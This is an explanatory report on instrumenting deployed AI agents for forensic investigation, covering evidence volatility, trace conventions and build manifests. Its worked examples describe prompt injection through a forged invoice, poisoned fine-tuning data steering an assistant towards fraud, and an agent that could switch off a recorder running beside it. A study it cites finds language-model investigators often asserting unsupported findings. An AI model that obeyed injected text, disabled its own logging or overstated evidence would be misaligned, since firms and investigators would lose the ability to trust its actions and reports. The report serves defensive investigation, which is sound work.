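# Instrumenting deployed AI systems for observation and forensic investigation

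## What forensic readiness means for an AI system

Forensic readiness is the preparation an organisation makes before an incident so that trustworthy evidence exists afterwards and an investigation is affordable. The idea comes from computer security, where investigators rely on log files and clocks that were set up before the break-in. Organisations that run AI systems need the same preparation, but the evidence is less familiar. When a language model approves a payment, it works from text that the surrounding software has just assembled and will soon discard unless someone has arranged to keep it. An investigator who wants to know why the payment went through needs that text, as well as a record of which model received it and with what settings and tools.

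Such an investigation therefore covers the whole *build*, which is everything that determines how a deployed AI system behaves. A build includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the settings that govern how it picks its words, the system prompt (standing instructions from the operator), the tools it can call and the retrieval store (documents the software searches for relevant passages). It also includes the code that serves the model to users and the *harness*, the software that assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Editing one line of the system prompt changes the build, even though the product's name and the model's version number stay the same.

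*Instrumentation* means the parts that engineers add to a system to record, test or measure its behaviour, such as a logger in the harness or a set of test questions that runs every night. A company can have a lot of instrumentation and still be unready for an investigation, for example if it tracks response times to the millisecond but deletes every prompt after a day.

### Origins in computer security

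Tan (2001), in *Forensic Readiness*, defined the term by two objectives, making the evidence from an incident as useful as possible and minimising the cost of the forensic work. He supported the second with results from a contest run by the Honeynet Project, whose members expose computers to attack in order to study the attackers. Thirteen participants analysed disk images of one compromised machine. The intruders had spent about two hours on it, while the analysts each spent between a few hours and more than 80. Tan put the average at 40 billable hours, excluding the time needed to copy the disks or restore the machine. Thirteen reports on one machine can't establish a general rate, but the imbalance explains why he wanted the preparation done early.

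Most of his advice was mundane. Administrators should send logs to a separate computer that an intruder on the first does not control, keep clocks synchronised so that records from different machines line up, and decide in advance who copies what. He warned that "what is not logged is lost." He also estimated that one good lead, such as the time of an intrusion alarm, could halve an 80-hour search.

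Robert Rowlingson's *A Ten Step Process for Forensic Readiness* (2004) turned the two objectives, raising the value of evidence and lowering the cost of an investigation, into a programme for a whole organisation. Adoption was slow. SCL's *New Forensic Readiness Guide* (2012) announced a handbook from the Information Assurance Advisory Council and repeated the handbook's complaint that organisations had little idea how to collect and preserve digital evidence. The practice has barely begun for AI agents. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for recording what groups of agents do, describes forensic readiness as established in conventional computing and absent from agentic systems.

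### How readiness differs from monitoring and from evaluation

A company that sells access to a language model normally has operational monitoring, or observability, which collects response times, error counts and samples of traffic so that staff can notice and fix problems. Evaluation before release tests a model with prepared questions or attacks to help decide whether to ship it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, distinguish forensics from both. Forensic work starts after an incident, its findings must survive a challenge in court or before a regulator, and the investigator rarely has access to the whole system.

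Records that must survive a challenge have to meet different standards from those kept for routine engineering. An engineer can find a slow server using averages and a sample of one request in a hundred, but an investigator needs the specific request in which the harm occurred. Tan had already advised administrators to keep for a while even the messages they knew were meaningless, and to move them to offline storage once the routine reports were done. An investigator must also show who has held a record and what they did to it, a history that lawyers call the chain of custody. Monitoring systems can supply the data, but their operators usually treat it as telemetry and don't keep this history.

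Evaluation results also cover only the build that was tested and the inputs the testers thought of, so they cannot show what a later build did with a particular client's message. They can still become evidence after an incident. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave at each stage of their life cycle, includes test and audit results because they record the state of a system at a known date. Investigators can use these results to narrow down when an abnormal behaviour first appeared.

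### One step of an agent, and the evidence it creates

An *agent* is a language model run in a loop in which it can call tools and act on their results. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate its parts with an invented example, in which a regulated financial advisory firm deploys an assistant bought from an outside provider. The assistant has a system prompt, a retrieval store, the history of each customer's conversations and a tool that executes transactions once certain policy checks pass. Over several weeks it begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and it eventually triggers a transaction that nobody authorised. Suppose an investigator wants to reconstruct the single step in which the assistant called the transaction tool.

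The step begins when the harness assembles the *context*, the full text that the model receives. It combines the system prompt with the client's message, earlier turns, passages from the retrieval store and the results of previous tool calls. The finished text is the best evidence. The search query, the identity and version of each retrieved passage, the prompt template and the result of any input filter help explain how the harness produced it. Storing only the separate parts is a poor substitute, because the harness may have shortened a long history or ranked the passages by a method that engineers have since changed.

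To produce its output, the model then breaks the context into tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a probability for every token it could write next. The serving software draws one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Sampling settings control how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens, and a random seed determines the outcome of each draw. Meanwhile, the accelerator (a graphics processor or similar chip) holds the model's activations, the intermediate numbers of the computation. It also holds a key-value cache, which stores results for earlier tokens so that the chip doesn't have to recompute them.

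From this stage, an investigator can hope to find the output, often including reasoning text that the client never saw, along with the seed, the settings and some identification of the weights. Sardianos and colleagues propose storing the seed, the sampling settings, a hash of the model (a short fingerprint computed from its files) and every tool response, so that someone can rerun the episode. Their scheme records an agent's account of its own reasoning as something that itself needs explaining, never as proof of a cause.

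If the output contains a request to use a tool, the harness parses it, checks whether the agent has permission and runs the tool. In the example, the request would name the transaction tool and give an account, a product and an amount. The harness can record the request and the outcome of the policy checks, and the payment system keeps records that neither the agent nor the harness wrote. If the two sets of records agree, they are stronger evidence than either alone, because an error or tampering in only one would show up as a mismatch.

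Finally, the tool returns a result, the harness adds it to the context, and the loop starts again. The evidence from this step is the raw response, the time it arrived, anything the harness trimmed from it, and any note the agent wrote to its long-term memory. Losing the response makes every later step harder to explain, because it was part of their input and may have carried a hidden instruction, an attack known as prompt injection.

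Sardianos and colleagues place recorders at five such points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages to other agents, writes to memory and the delegation of tasks. They reason that an agent cannot bypass these points and still act. They concede that an effect leaves no visible gap in the record if it travels through a channel nobody thought to monitor. A trace is the record that links the steps of one task.

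### Two meanings of "AI forensics"

People use the phrase "AI forensics" in two ways. In much of the literature, it refers to AI tools that help investigators, such as software that sorts seized files or classifies images in an ordinary criminal case. Staeves and colleagues call that "AI for forensics" and reserve "AI forensics" for investigations of an AI system itself. Only these investigations depend on how engineers instrumented the system, and this report uses the term in that sense from here on.

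Baggili and Behzadan (2019) gave the first working definition of AI forensics in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*. They described it as a branch of digital forensics that covers the tools and procedures for extracting, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in AI-enabled systems. They wanted it to answer the questions a court or an insurer would ask: what sequence of events led to the failure, where it took place, whether someone caused it maliciously, who is responsible, and whether anyone could have prevented it. They also adopted a US legal standard, the Daubert process, under which a court asks whether an expert's method is testable, has a known error rate, has been peer reviewed and is generally accepted in its field.

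Baggili and Behzadan divided the evidence by where a fault might be. Training forensics examines the data and the learning procedure. Substrate forensics covers the hardware and software that host the system, where even a stray bit-flip in memory can cause a failure. Application forensics uses the usage and login records of the product around the model. Model forensics examines whether the model is authentic, who made it and whether it hides a backdoor. Edwards (2022) later treated model forensics as a separate field, centred on what investigators can learn from model files.

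Researchers have since raised two objections to the founding definition. Staeves and colleagues point out that it leaves out AI systems that did not fail, such as a chatbot that gave a criminal the help he asked for and whose logs now matter to the case. Dehghantanha and Homayoun find it too centred on the model, with little to offer on serving software, retrieval stores or the records of agents' actions, which hold much of the evidence in current incidents. Both objections seem right, and both are reasons for the field to pay more attention to the records a system produces while in use.

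### What disappears first

Some of the evidence from an agent's step lasts for milliseconds and some for years. Investigators of ordinary computers have long used an *order of volatility*, a ranking of evidence by how fast it disappears, to decide what to collect first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a nine-layer order of volatility for AI systems.

| Layer | What it holds | What it takes to capture it |
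|---|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator memory | Activations, key-value cache, unfinished computations | Instruments in place before the incident; recovery afterwards is largely an aspiration |
| 2. Assembled context | The full text the model received, including retrieved passages | Logging or interception where the software serves the model; otherwise it usually goes when the request ends |
| 3. Traffic in transit | Requests, responses and outgoing tool calls | A proxy or network recorder running at that moment |
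| 4. Host memory | The state of the serving process and the agent software in the server's main memory | A conventional memory image, though tools for reading AI software's structures are immature |
| 5. Serving logs | Requests, responses and routing decisions | Logging switched on in advance; after that, an ordinary copy |
| 6. Retrieval store | Documents and the numerical index used to search them | A dated snapshot before anyone adds, removes or re-indexes documents |
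| 7. Agent traces and memory | Stored records of the agent's actions and its accumulated notes | Agent software that writes them down, which is common but not guaranteed |
| 8. Weights and checkpoints | The trained model and saved stages of its training | A copy and a hash, easy for whoever holds the files |
| 9. Training data and lineage | The data and process that produced the model | In most cases, the cooperation of the original developer |

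The ranking is based on how serving systems work and includes no measured lifetimes. A firm that deletes its agent traces every night and edits its retrieval store once a year would have to swap those two layers in the ranking. Durability also depends on the investigator's access. The developer has the weights as a stable file, but an outsider who reaches the model over the internet can no longer examine the system that caused the harm if the provider replaces the weights overnight, which it can do without announcing it.

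*Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (RFC 3227; Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) is the model for the list. Its example runs from processor registers and cache, through main memory and the tables that track processes and network routes, to temporary files, disk, remote logs, the physical layout of the network and archival media. Its instructions suit an investigator at a running computer, who should not shut the machine down before collection is complete or trust the programs installed on it, and should collect evidence before analysing it.

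Both lists start with working memory and end with material that lasts for years, but RFC 3227 ranks the storage of a single machine, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the stages of a pipeline whose parts may belong to several companies. A competent investigator can copy most of a machine's storage after an incident is detected, provided the power stays on. But keeping a server running does not recover the context of a request it has already finished, so the top three layers of their list have to be collected during normal operation, before anyone suspects a problem.

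Brezinski and Killalea also list the conditions computer evidence must meet to be usable in court. One of these, authenticity, is especially hard to meet for AI. Evidence is authentic if someone can tie it positively to the incident, which is routine for a seized disk. Doing this for a model behind a provider's interface would require an attestation, which outside investigators usually don't have. An attestation is a verifiable, dated statement of which build produced a given output.

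### Three levels of access

The evidence an investigator can collect depends on their access to the system, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun organise their scheme around this. *White-box access* means having the model's weights, training settings and training data. *Grey-box access* means having deployment records, such as logs, prompts, the retrieval store and the history of tool calls, but not the weights. *Black-box access* means having only inputs, outputs and their timing. The labels describe what an investigator has, so the same organisation may have different access in different cases.

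In the financial assistant case, all three kinds of investigator look at the same events. They start with several candidate causes: poisoned training examples, a corrupted entry in the retrieval store, a prompt injection, a model update, or a weakness in how the transaction tool checks permission.

The advisory firm has grey-box access. It freezes the retrieval store and exports its tool-call records with hashes and timestamps. Its analysts suspect one entry in the store, but that entry alone does not reproduce the behaviour. The logs show that the policy checks ran as configured. The firm can describe with medium confidence how the harm passed through its own systems, but it cannot inspect the model's internals.

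The provider can investigate the steering because it preserves the weights and the data it used for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a general model to a purpose. Its staff use training-data attribution, a family of methods that estimate which training examples most influenced an output, and trace the steering to poisoned examples. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate that finding as high confidence.

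The regulator comes last and has black-box access. It has the reported outputs, whatever the firm chooses to hand over and a version label for the model. It later learns that the provider has already updated the model. Its experts build a surrogate that approximates the original model and use it to show that the harmful behaviour was systematic. They cannot tell whether the model or the inputs people gave it caused the behaviour, so their conclusion rates as low confidence.

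The example starts from a failure whose cause was decided in advance, so it illustrates the reasoning but cannot show how often each kind of investigator would be right. The "high" rating also deserves some caution, because Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves call attribution methods indicators and warn that in large models they are approximate and hard for others to reproduce. In practice, white-box access does not include the other two kinds of access. The poisoned examples may explain why the assistant pushed the product, but the unauthorised transaction went through the firm's tool, and the firm holds that tool's records. Sardianos and colleagues expect the evidence from a realistic incident to be spread across the model provider, the maker of the agent software, the supplier of each tool and the company that deployed the resulting system.

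### Why the evidence and the investigator rarely meet

Comparing the order of volatility with the levels of access shows a pattern that Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the volatility reachability inversion. The short-lived evidence (activations, context, traffic in transit) survives only if someone had already installed instruments to capture it. The lasting evidence, the weights and training data, usually stays with the developer. The firm that first notices the harm is left with the evidence between these extremes, namely its logs, agent traces and the state of its retrieval store, and it has those only if it chose to keep them.

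How much the firm loses by lacking the weights is open to dispute. Dehghantanha and Homayoun regard the durable layers as often the most revealing about causes. Staeves and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice, telling investigators to start with ordinary documents, audit results and version histories, and to treat the model as a last resort because no reliable method for analysing it exists yet. They sorted pairs of questions and evidence by whether current techniques suffice. They found that established techniques can show what actions an AI system took, but that nobody has developed the techniques needed to link those actions to a user's input or to predict how training data shaped the model. If they are right, a firm with complete logs can determine what its assistant did about as well as the provider could. The firm is less able to explain why, but the provider's advantage there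 is smaller than it looks because the provider also lacks reliable methods for analysing the model.

The important decisions come before the incident. In the design by Sardianos and colleagues, the operator publishes a signed *readiness profile* before the system starts work. The profile lists the channels the operator records and the known channels it does not, and states how long the operator will keep the results. An investigator can then distinguish evidence that never existed from evidence that has gone missing, and only missing evidence is suspicious.

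The profile also limits what anyone may claim later. Without protected recording, every finding remains a hypothesis. With recording and provisions for replay in place, an investigator may make claims about causes, but no more. Naming a responsible party requires corroboration from independent recorders in separate organisations, under commitments those organisations made in advance. Investigation after the event cannot raise a case to a higher level. The scheme is only a proposal, and Sardianos and colleagues leave open whether an operator could sustain it at normal traffic.

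Dehghantanha and Homayoun are similarly frank about the workflow they derive from their levels of access. They call it "a first scaffold, not a validated standard" and have not tried it on a body of real investigations. Staeves and colleagues checked their catalogue against one real case, the US National Transportation Safety Board's inquiry into the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. They found 30 pieces of AI-related evidence in the public file. Of these, 26 were policies, technical documentation, audits or the fleet's crash history, which any well-run company might keep. The other four came from the car in use and include the record of when its software identified the pedestrian and how it reacted.

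## Recording what an agent saw and did

An agent may call a model a dozen times and run several tools to complete one request. Engineers record this work as a trace, which is made up of records called *spans*. Each span describes one operation, such as a model call or a file read. It contains the trace's identifier, its own identifier, its start and end times, and the identifier of its parent, the larger operation it belonged to. The parent identifiers link the spans into a tree.

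*AI agent observability*, a guide from the monitoring software vendor Sentry, shows such a tree for a research agent. The root is a web request, and the agent's whole run is beneath it. The run contains three model calls alternating with three tool calls. The last tool call hands the task to a second agent, whose own model call and tool call appear below it. Ordinary monitoring would report only that the web request succeeded and how long it took. With the tree, an engineer can find a model call that picked the wrong tool, even if everything after it ran normally.

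### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats and software for traces, so records from different programs can go into one database. Its *semantic conventions* are agreed names for the fields in a span. According to the database company Greptime (2026), the older conventions covered web requests, remote procedure calls and database queries, but not agent runs. The conventions for generative AI add spans for creating and running agents, calling models, retrieving documents and executing tools.

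They are widely used but unfinished. OpenTelemetry gives them the status "Development", and a notice on its site, *Moved*, directs readers to a separate repository where work continues. *Day 29｜展望* (Fngi, 2026), a practitioner's blog post from 8 October, described them as not yet stable.

Investigators have to account for changes in field names. OpenTelemetry tells libraries that use names from version 1.36 or earlier to keep using them unless the operator opts in to newer ones, so two parts of one system can label the same thing differently. Commercial products add further variants. Cloudflare's service for relaying model calls records the prompt in `gen_ai.prompt_json`, according to its *OpenTelemetry* documentation, while OpenTelemetry's specification uses `gen_ai.input.messages`. Fngi warns that a dashboard that filters on an outdated name can lose data without raising an error. A search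 for evidence can fail in the same way, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that nothing happened.

The main fields appear in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, in the edition that preceded the move. Every model-call span must record the operation and the provider. It should also record the requested model, the conversation identifier and the random seed where available. Recommended fields include the model that answered, the sampling settings, the token counts and the reason the model stopped. A tool span records the tool's name and an identifier for the call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds an identifier, name and version for the agent.

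None of these fields contains the text the model read or wrote. Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, libraries should not capture system instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive, but should let operators turn capture on. Tool arguments, tool results and retrieved documents are also off by default. The record of a retrieved document need only include an identifier and a relevance score, not the passage itself. TrueFoundry, a vendor of AI infrastructure, notes that support for capturing content still varies by programming language.

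An operator who turns capture on can put the text directly in the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for testing before release. For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, it recommends storing the text elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting a reference in the span. It has not yet defined a common way to write that reference. Libraries may also let operators shorten the text or alter it before storage, for instance to remove personal data. Such changes can protect privacy, but an investigator needs to know about them because the stored copy is no longer the exact context the model received.

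### A payment, record by record

Suppose a bookkeeper, M. Ortiz, asks her firm's payments assistant to pay the March invoice from a supplier called Harlow. The invoice came by email, and someone has changed the account number on it. The assistant reads the file and sends €1,840 to the altered account number. The firm records the six spans below under one trace identifier. The table omits the final model call, in which the assistant tells Ortiz that it has paid.

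| Span | Parent | Operation | Context reference | Tool arguments | Result | Approval | Acting identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | None | Run agent | c1: system prompt and Ortiz's request | None | "Invoice paid" | None | Assistant, for M. Ortiz |
| s2 | s1 | Call model | c1 | None | Requests `read_file`, call k1 | None | Assistant |
| s3 | s1 | Run `read_file`, call k1 | None | harlow-march.pdf | d1: invoice text, with account ending 4471 | None needed | Assistant, with read-only file access |
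| s4 | s1 | Call model | c2: c1, the output of s2, and d1 | None | Requests `send_money`, call k2 | None | Assistant |
| s5 | s1 | Check payment policy for call k2 | None | €1,840, account ending 4471 | Allowed | Rule 12: automatic below €2,000 | Policy service |
| s6 | s1 | Run `send_money`, call k2 | None | €1,840, account ending 4471 | Accepted, bank reference B702 | s5 | Assistant, for M. Ortiz, with the firm's bank credential |

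An investigator would begin with the bank reference, which leads to s6. Its approval field points to s5, where a rule allowed the payment without human review. The call identifier k2 leads back to s4, the model call that requested the payment, and from there to c2, the text the model was given. The account number appears in the invoice, d1, and nowhere in Ortiz's request. The firm can therefore say where the number came from and which control failed to stop the payment, but not why the model used the number from the invoice.

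| Field | Question it answers | What the firm cannot establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Span and parent identifiers | Which operations belonged to this task? | Whether the file read and the payment were part of the same job |
| Call identifier | Which model output requested this tool call? | Which of several similar requests produced this payment |
| Context reference | What text did the model have at that moment? | Whether the account number came from Ortiz, the invoice or another source |
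| Tool arguments | What did the agent try to do? | The amount and account the agent submitted, as opposed to those in the bank's records |
| Result | What came back? | What the invoice contained when the agent read it, and whether the payment went through |
| Approval | Who or what allowed the action? | Whether a person, a rule or nothing at all stood in the way |
| Acting identity | Whose authority did the agent use? | Whether this user, another user or another agent was behind the payment |

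Most of this would be missing if the firm had kept OpenTelemetry's defaults. The trace would contain one agent, three calls to a named model with their token counts (the third is the final message to Ortiz), and two tools that finished without an error. It would not contain the amount, the account number or the invoice. An investigator could link s4 to s6 only by timing, because a tool span includes the call identifier by default, but the matching identifier in the model's output is part of the optional message text. Even with every option turned on, the approval and acting identity columns would be empty, because OpenTelemetry defines no fields for them on tool spans, so the firm would have to add its own.

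The table has no column for the model's reasoning. In a guide to handling incidents that involve agents, the trade publication SC Media argues that firms shouldn't require captured reasoning as evidence, because most production systems don't expose it. It recommends a *decision trace* instead, which records what the agent had available at each step, what it selected and what came back. Reasoning summaries can supplement the trace, but nobody has verified that they match the model's computation. In the payment case, the decision trace is enough to follow the account number back to the invoice.

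### Findings that are right but unsupported

The account number was easy to find because c2 refers to document d1. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, tested what happens when such a link is missing. They used saved runs from AgentDojo Banking, a simulated bank in which researchers test agents against prompt injection. Before each tool call, the agents, built on three commercial models, had to list the labels (such as "in-3") of the inputs they were relying on. A fixed rule selected one action and one value, such as a recipient's account number, from each run where it found a suitable value (64 of 96).

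Two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then acted as investigators. For each case they had to determine whether the value appeared in the user's request, which earlier records contained it, and which of those records the agent had cited. They could also answer that the evidence was insufficient. In one case, the agent read a bill, sent money to the account on it and cited "in-3". An investigator would need a table linking labels to records to confirm that "in-3" means the bill, even though the bill is the obvious candidate.

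In 28 of the 64 cases, answering the citation question required that table. When Yun and colleagues withheld it, Sonnet's answers acknowledged this in two cases and made an unsupported claim in the other 26. Of those claims, 22 matched the complete logs, which Sonnet had not been given, so scoring only the answers would have counted them as correct. Luna made 21 unsupported claims, 12 of which matched the logs. With the table, Sonnet gave a supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21.

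Across all 64 cases, the evidence justified 49 of Sonnet's citation answers with the table and 26 without it. The number that matched the complete logs rose only from 46 to 49. Many of Sonnet's answers stayed the same, but the table made it possible to check them. Agreement between the two models did not show that the evidence justified an answer, since both made the same correct guess in 11 cases without the table. Replacing the labels with random strings reduced Luna's unsupported claims to 14 but left Sonnet's at 26.

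A simple program that matched text and looked up rows in the table answered or abstained correctly every time. Firms should use such a program for questions of this sort and keep language models for work that needs interpretation. The agent's own explanation was also little help. In a separate comparison, when Yun and colleagues added it to the tool logs, Luna found every earlier record containing the value in 55 cases, down from 60, and Sonnet did so in 63, down from 64.

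A claim lacks support by definition when the link is missing, so the experimental finding is that these two models usually filled the gap with a guess. Yun and colleagues removed the links on purpose, so their numbers don't show how often real logs lack them. They also used only 13 tasks in one simulated bank and didn't test human investigators. Still, any firm that already assigns such labels can fix the problem with little effort by keeping the table and exporting it with the records.

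### Where to put the recorder

The most direct place to record is inside the application, in the harness. Code there can capture every row of the payment table, including the policy check, which may never leave the firm's own software. How much it captures depends on how thoroughly engineers have instrumented each component. OpenTelemetry notes that developers' own code often runs tools directly, and urges developers to add spans by hand where automatic recording misses a call. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes how, for each agent framework, engineers have to find places to attach the recording code, map the framework's operations to the conventions, test the output and keep up as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry is now trying out a team of agents for much of this work, with engineers reviewing the result.

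Recording inside the application also has a security weakness. The recorder runs in the same program as the agent, or at least on the same machine, so an agent that can edit files or run commands there may be able to switch it off. Sardianos and colleagues therefore place their recorders outside the agents' reach, so that investigators don't have to rely on logs kept by the agent they are investigating.

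A gateway, the kind of relay service that Cloudflare sells, sits between the application and the model. Cloudflare says it exports the model, provider, token counts, estimated cost, prompt and response for each call. In the payment case, a gateway would record c1 and c2 as the harness sent them, along with both tool requests. It would not record the policy check or the payment itself. It would record the result of `send_money` only when the harness passed it to the model in a later call, and only in the form the harness sent. A gateway does not record calls that bypass it.

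Linking the gateway's records to other records also depends on the application. Cloudflare attaches a call to the application's trace if the application sends the trace identifier with the call. The application also supplies the user names. If a bug in the application labels every call with the same user, the gateway's records will contain the same error, and comparing them with the application's log won't show who was using the system.

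A third option is to record at the operating-system level. *AgentSight* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) does this on Linux with eBPF, a facility for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel. It captures an agent's encrypted model traffic in readable form and records system events, such as the launch of a new process. A correlation engine and a second language model then try to connect the traffic to the events. *AgentSight* needs no changes to the application, and it records activity that application traces often omit. For example, if an agent runs a script that starts another program to upload a file, the application may log only the command that ran the script.

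In the payment case, such a recorder could show that the assistant opened the invoice file and then connected to the bank. It would not identify the rule that approved the payment or record anything on the bank's side. A firm whose agents run on a provider's servers has no operating system of its own to monitor. Sardianos and colleagues raise a more basic objection: one agent step influences the next through text, and the kernel does not record that a sentence in an invoice led to a payment. AgentSight partly meets this objection because it also captures the text. But a connection proposed by a second language model is an inference, and Yun and colleagues' results are a good reason to check it against identifiers.

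Providers are starting to supply records themselves. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reported that Anthropic had begun a public beta of trace export in October. The export uses the OpenTelemetry format and covers direct calls to Anthropic's models, agents that Anthropic hosts, and programs built with its development kits. For a hosted agent, these traces may be the most detailed record a customer can get.

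A firm that lets agents make payments would benefit from combining the first two methods, using application spans to record approvals and tool results and a gateway to keep an independent copy of the context. Operating-system records are worth the effort when agents can run arbitrary commands.

### Models on a personal computer

Someone who runs a model on their own machine usually has none of these recorders, so an investigator depends on whatever the software saves. Murtuza (*Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, 2026) examined LM Studio, Ollama and llama.cpp, three popular programs for running models locally. He ran a script of ten prompts through each program on both Windows and Linux, shut the machines down normally, and then searched the disks.

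LM Studio left the most evidence. Murtuza recovered all ten prompts and all ten responses, with timestamps, the model's name and the settings. He also recovered every prompt he had typed at the command line in Ollama, but its history file held no responses and omitted prompts sent by other software. With llama.cpp, prompts included in the launch command survived in the computer's command history, but prompts he typed during an interactive session left nothing on disk. The only way to recover those might be to copy the machine's memory while the program is running.

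The gap in Ollama's history matters most for agents, because a harness normally reaches a local model through its programming interface rather than the command line. Ollama's server log may contain the full text, but only if someone had turned on debug logging. LM Studio keeps a separate store of requests from other programs. It also caches text from uploaded documents, and the cached text can outlast the originals. Its chat history contains what the user typed, not the fully formatted prompt the model received. That prompt appears in a live log, which LM Studio discards unless the user saves it to a file.

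These results cover one version of each program from August 2025, tested on clean virtual machines. Murtuza gives LM Studio's version as 0.3.24 but lists installer files labelled 0.2.22, so investigators should check the file locations against the version on the machine they are examining. He also suggests that a suspect's choice of llama.cpp may indicate technical sophistication and awareness of forensics. This is weak evidence at best, since llama.cpp is a standard tool that people choose for its speed and modest hardware requirements.

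### Who acted for whom

The payment case involves one agent working for one person. Suppose the assistant had instead passed the invoice to a separate banking agent, which then made the transfer. If both agents use the same trace identifier, the span tree shows the banking agent's work beneath the assistant's, but not what authority the assistant could delegate. If both agents use the same bank credential, the bank's log can't distinguish them.

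The firm therefore needs a record each time one party delegates to another. Each record should identify both parties and include the instruction, the permissions and their limits, and the earlier delegation it depends on. In g1, the firm might record that Ortiz told the assistant to pay Harlow's March invoice, up to €2,000. In g2, which depends on g1, it would record that the assistant told the banking agent to send €1,840 to the account ending 4471. An investigator could tell from these records that the banking agent followed its instructions and that the account number first appeared at the assistant's step. Without them, the firm might shut down the banking agent and leave the assistant running, able to accept another forged invoice.

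Much of the current work on this problem goes back to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which assesses three measures for making agents' activities visible: identifiers that let others know which agent they are dealing with, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. Identifiers and logs are most useful together, because a log entry that lists only "service account 7" does not show which agent or person was involved.

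SC Media's guide lists four records for responders to collect: the agent's entry in a register of approved agents, the record of when it received its credentials, the identity of whoever dispatched it, and the log of delegations. Responders start with the credential that performed the action and work backwards to the original human authorisation. The guide suggests testing whether the firm can produce that whole chain for any active credential within two minutes. It acknowledges that few organisations have a register good enough for this and recommends keeping a list of the most consequential agents by hand in the meantime.

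The chain of authorisation is harder to maintain across organisations. Sardianos and colleagues report that no identity standard in production use traces an agent's authorisation back to the person who gave it. Their design records each delegation as a typed link in a graph, using an existing web provenance standard that includes a relation for acting on someone's behalf. They place it alongside other proposals, including *Auditable Agents* (2026), and object that the methods in this literature depend on whatever records the agent's activity being trustworthy. They particularly worry that someone could spread a harmful act across many interchangeable agents, so that removing any one of them would have made no difference. Delegation records don't prevent this, but they can show that the agents were all acting on one instruction.

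### How sampling loses the run that matters

A busy system produces more traces than its operators want to keep, so most operators keep only a sample. In *head sampling*, software decides at the start of a task whether to record it, usually at random and at a fixed rate. In *tail sampling*, a collector holds the task's spans until the task ends and then applies rules, such as keeping every trace with an error or an unusually long delay.

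Head sampling at one per cent is enough to estimate average response times, but it leaves a 99 per cent chance that the system never recorded the trace of a particular fraudulent payment. If the same forged invoice led to ten payments, the chance of having at least one of their traces is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. If the assistant and the banking agent keep separate traces and sample them independently, the chance of having both traces of a particular payment is one in 10,000.

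Better sampling rules at the start of a task can't do much to identify which records to keep, because the facts that would make a record worth keeping don't exist yet. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that libraries should supply when a span begins so that sampling software can use them. For a model call, these are the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. For a tool call, the only field listed is the operation. Neither list includes the arguments or the result.

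Tail sampling can use the whole trace, but rules written for performance work can miss harmful actions. A rule that keeps only slow or failed tasks would discard the payment to the forged account, which finished at normal speed and without an error. A rule that keeps every trace containing `send_money` would save it, but such rules cover only the kinds of harm that someone anticipated. The collector also has limited memory, so it may have to decide whether to keep the first spans of an hours-long task before the task ends.

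Operators can avoid much of the problem by separating content from timing data. OpenTelemetry says that a library which supports uploading text to separate storage should do so whether or not the sampling software keeps the span. A firm could then sample its performance data as it likes and still retain every context and model response. However, the reference to the stored text is normally in the span, so it is lost if the span is discarded. The upload code receives the span, so it can copy the trace and span identifiers into the stored file. Tool arguments, approvals and delegation records need the same treatment. The simplest policy for actions that move money or change permissions is to record all of them.

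## Identifying the exact build and running it again

A complete trace of the Harlow payment shows what the assistant did on one occasion. To learn whether it would send the money again, an investigator has to rerun the model call that requested the payment, using the same build. The firm can identify that build later if it keeps a *build manifest*, a dated list of the exact identifiers of every component that shapes the assistant's behaviour. Every trace should include the identifier of the manifest in force at the time.

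### What a build manifest has to fix

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, a design for making model servers reproducible, express the output *y* of one model call as:

*y* = *F*(*x*, *s*; *M*, *D*, *T*; *B*)

Here *x* is the prompt and *s* is the random seed. *M* is the model's code and weights. *D* is the deployment, which includes the serving software, its version, the type of graphics processor and how the software divides the model among several processors. *T* is a set of fixed values that determine which *kernels* the server uses. Kernels are small programs that each run one calculation on the processor. *B* is the state of the batch, which includes the other requests the server is handling at that moment and any text it has cached. The trace supplies *x* and *s*, and a manifest can fix *M*, *D* and *T*. But *B* changes constantly, and on ordinary servers it affects the output.

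The formula covers a single call, so a manifest for an agent also needs to list the parts that assemble the prompt and act on the answer.

| Component | What to record | What can change without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hash of each file, including fine-tuned additions | A retrained model can keep the same name |
| Tokenizer | A hash of its files and of the template that formats messages | The same text can reach the model as different tokens |
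| Numerical precision | The number format of the weights and key-value cache | A provider can serve a compressed copy of the model |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, cut-offs, seed and sampling algorithm | One seed gives different words under different algorithms |
| System prompt | The full text | One edited line can change a decision |
| Tool definitions | The descriptions the model reads and the version of each tool's code | A reworded description can lead the model to pick another tool |
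| Retrieval snapshot | A dated copy of the documents and search index | The same search can return different passages |
| Harness | Code version and configuration | A new version may trim a long history differently |
| Serving code and hardware | Engine version, kernel settings, type and number of processors | The same sum can round differently |

Temperature controls how random each draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token. Cut-offs exclude unlikely tokens from the draw.

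A hash can confirm that a file is the right one but can't restore a deleted file, so the firm also has to keep the files or have an agreement with whoever does.

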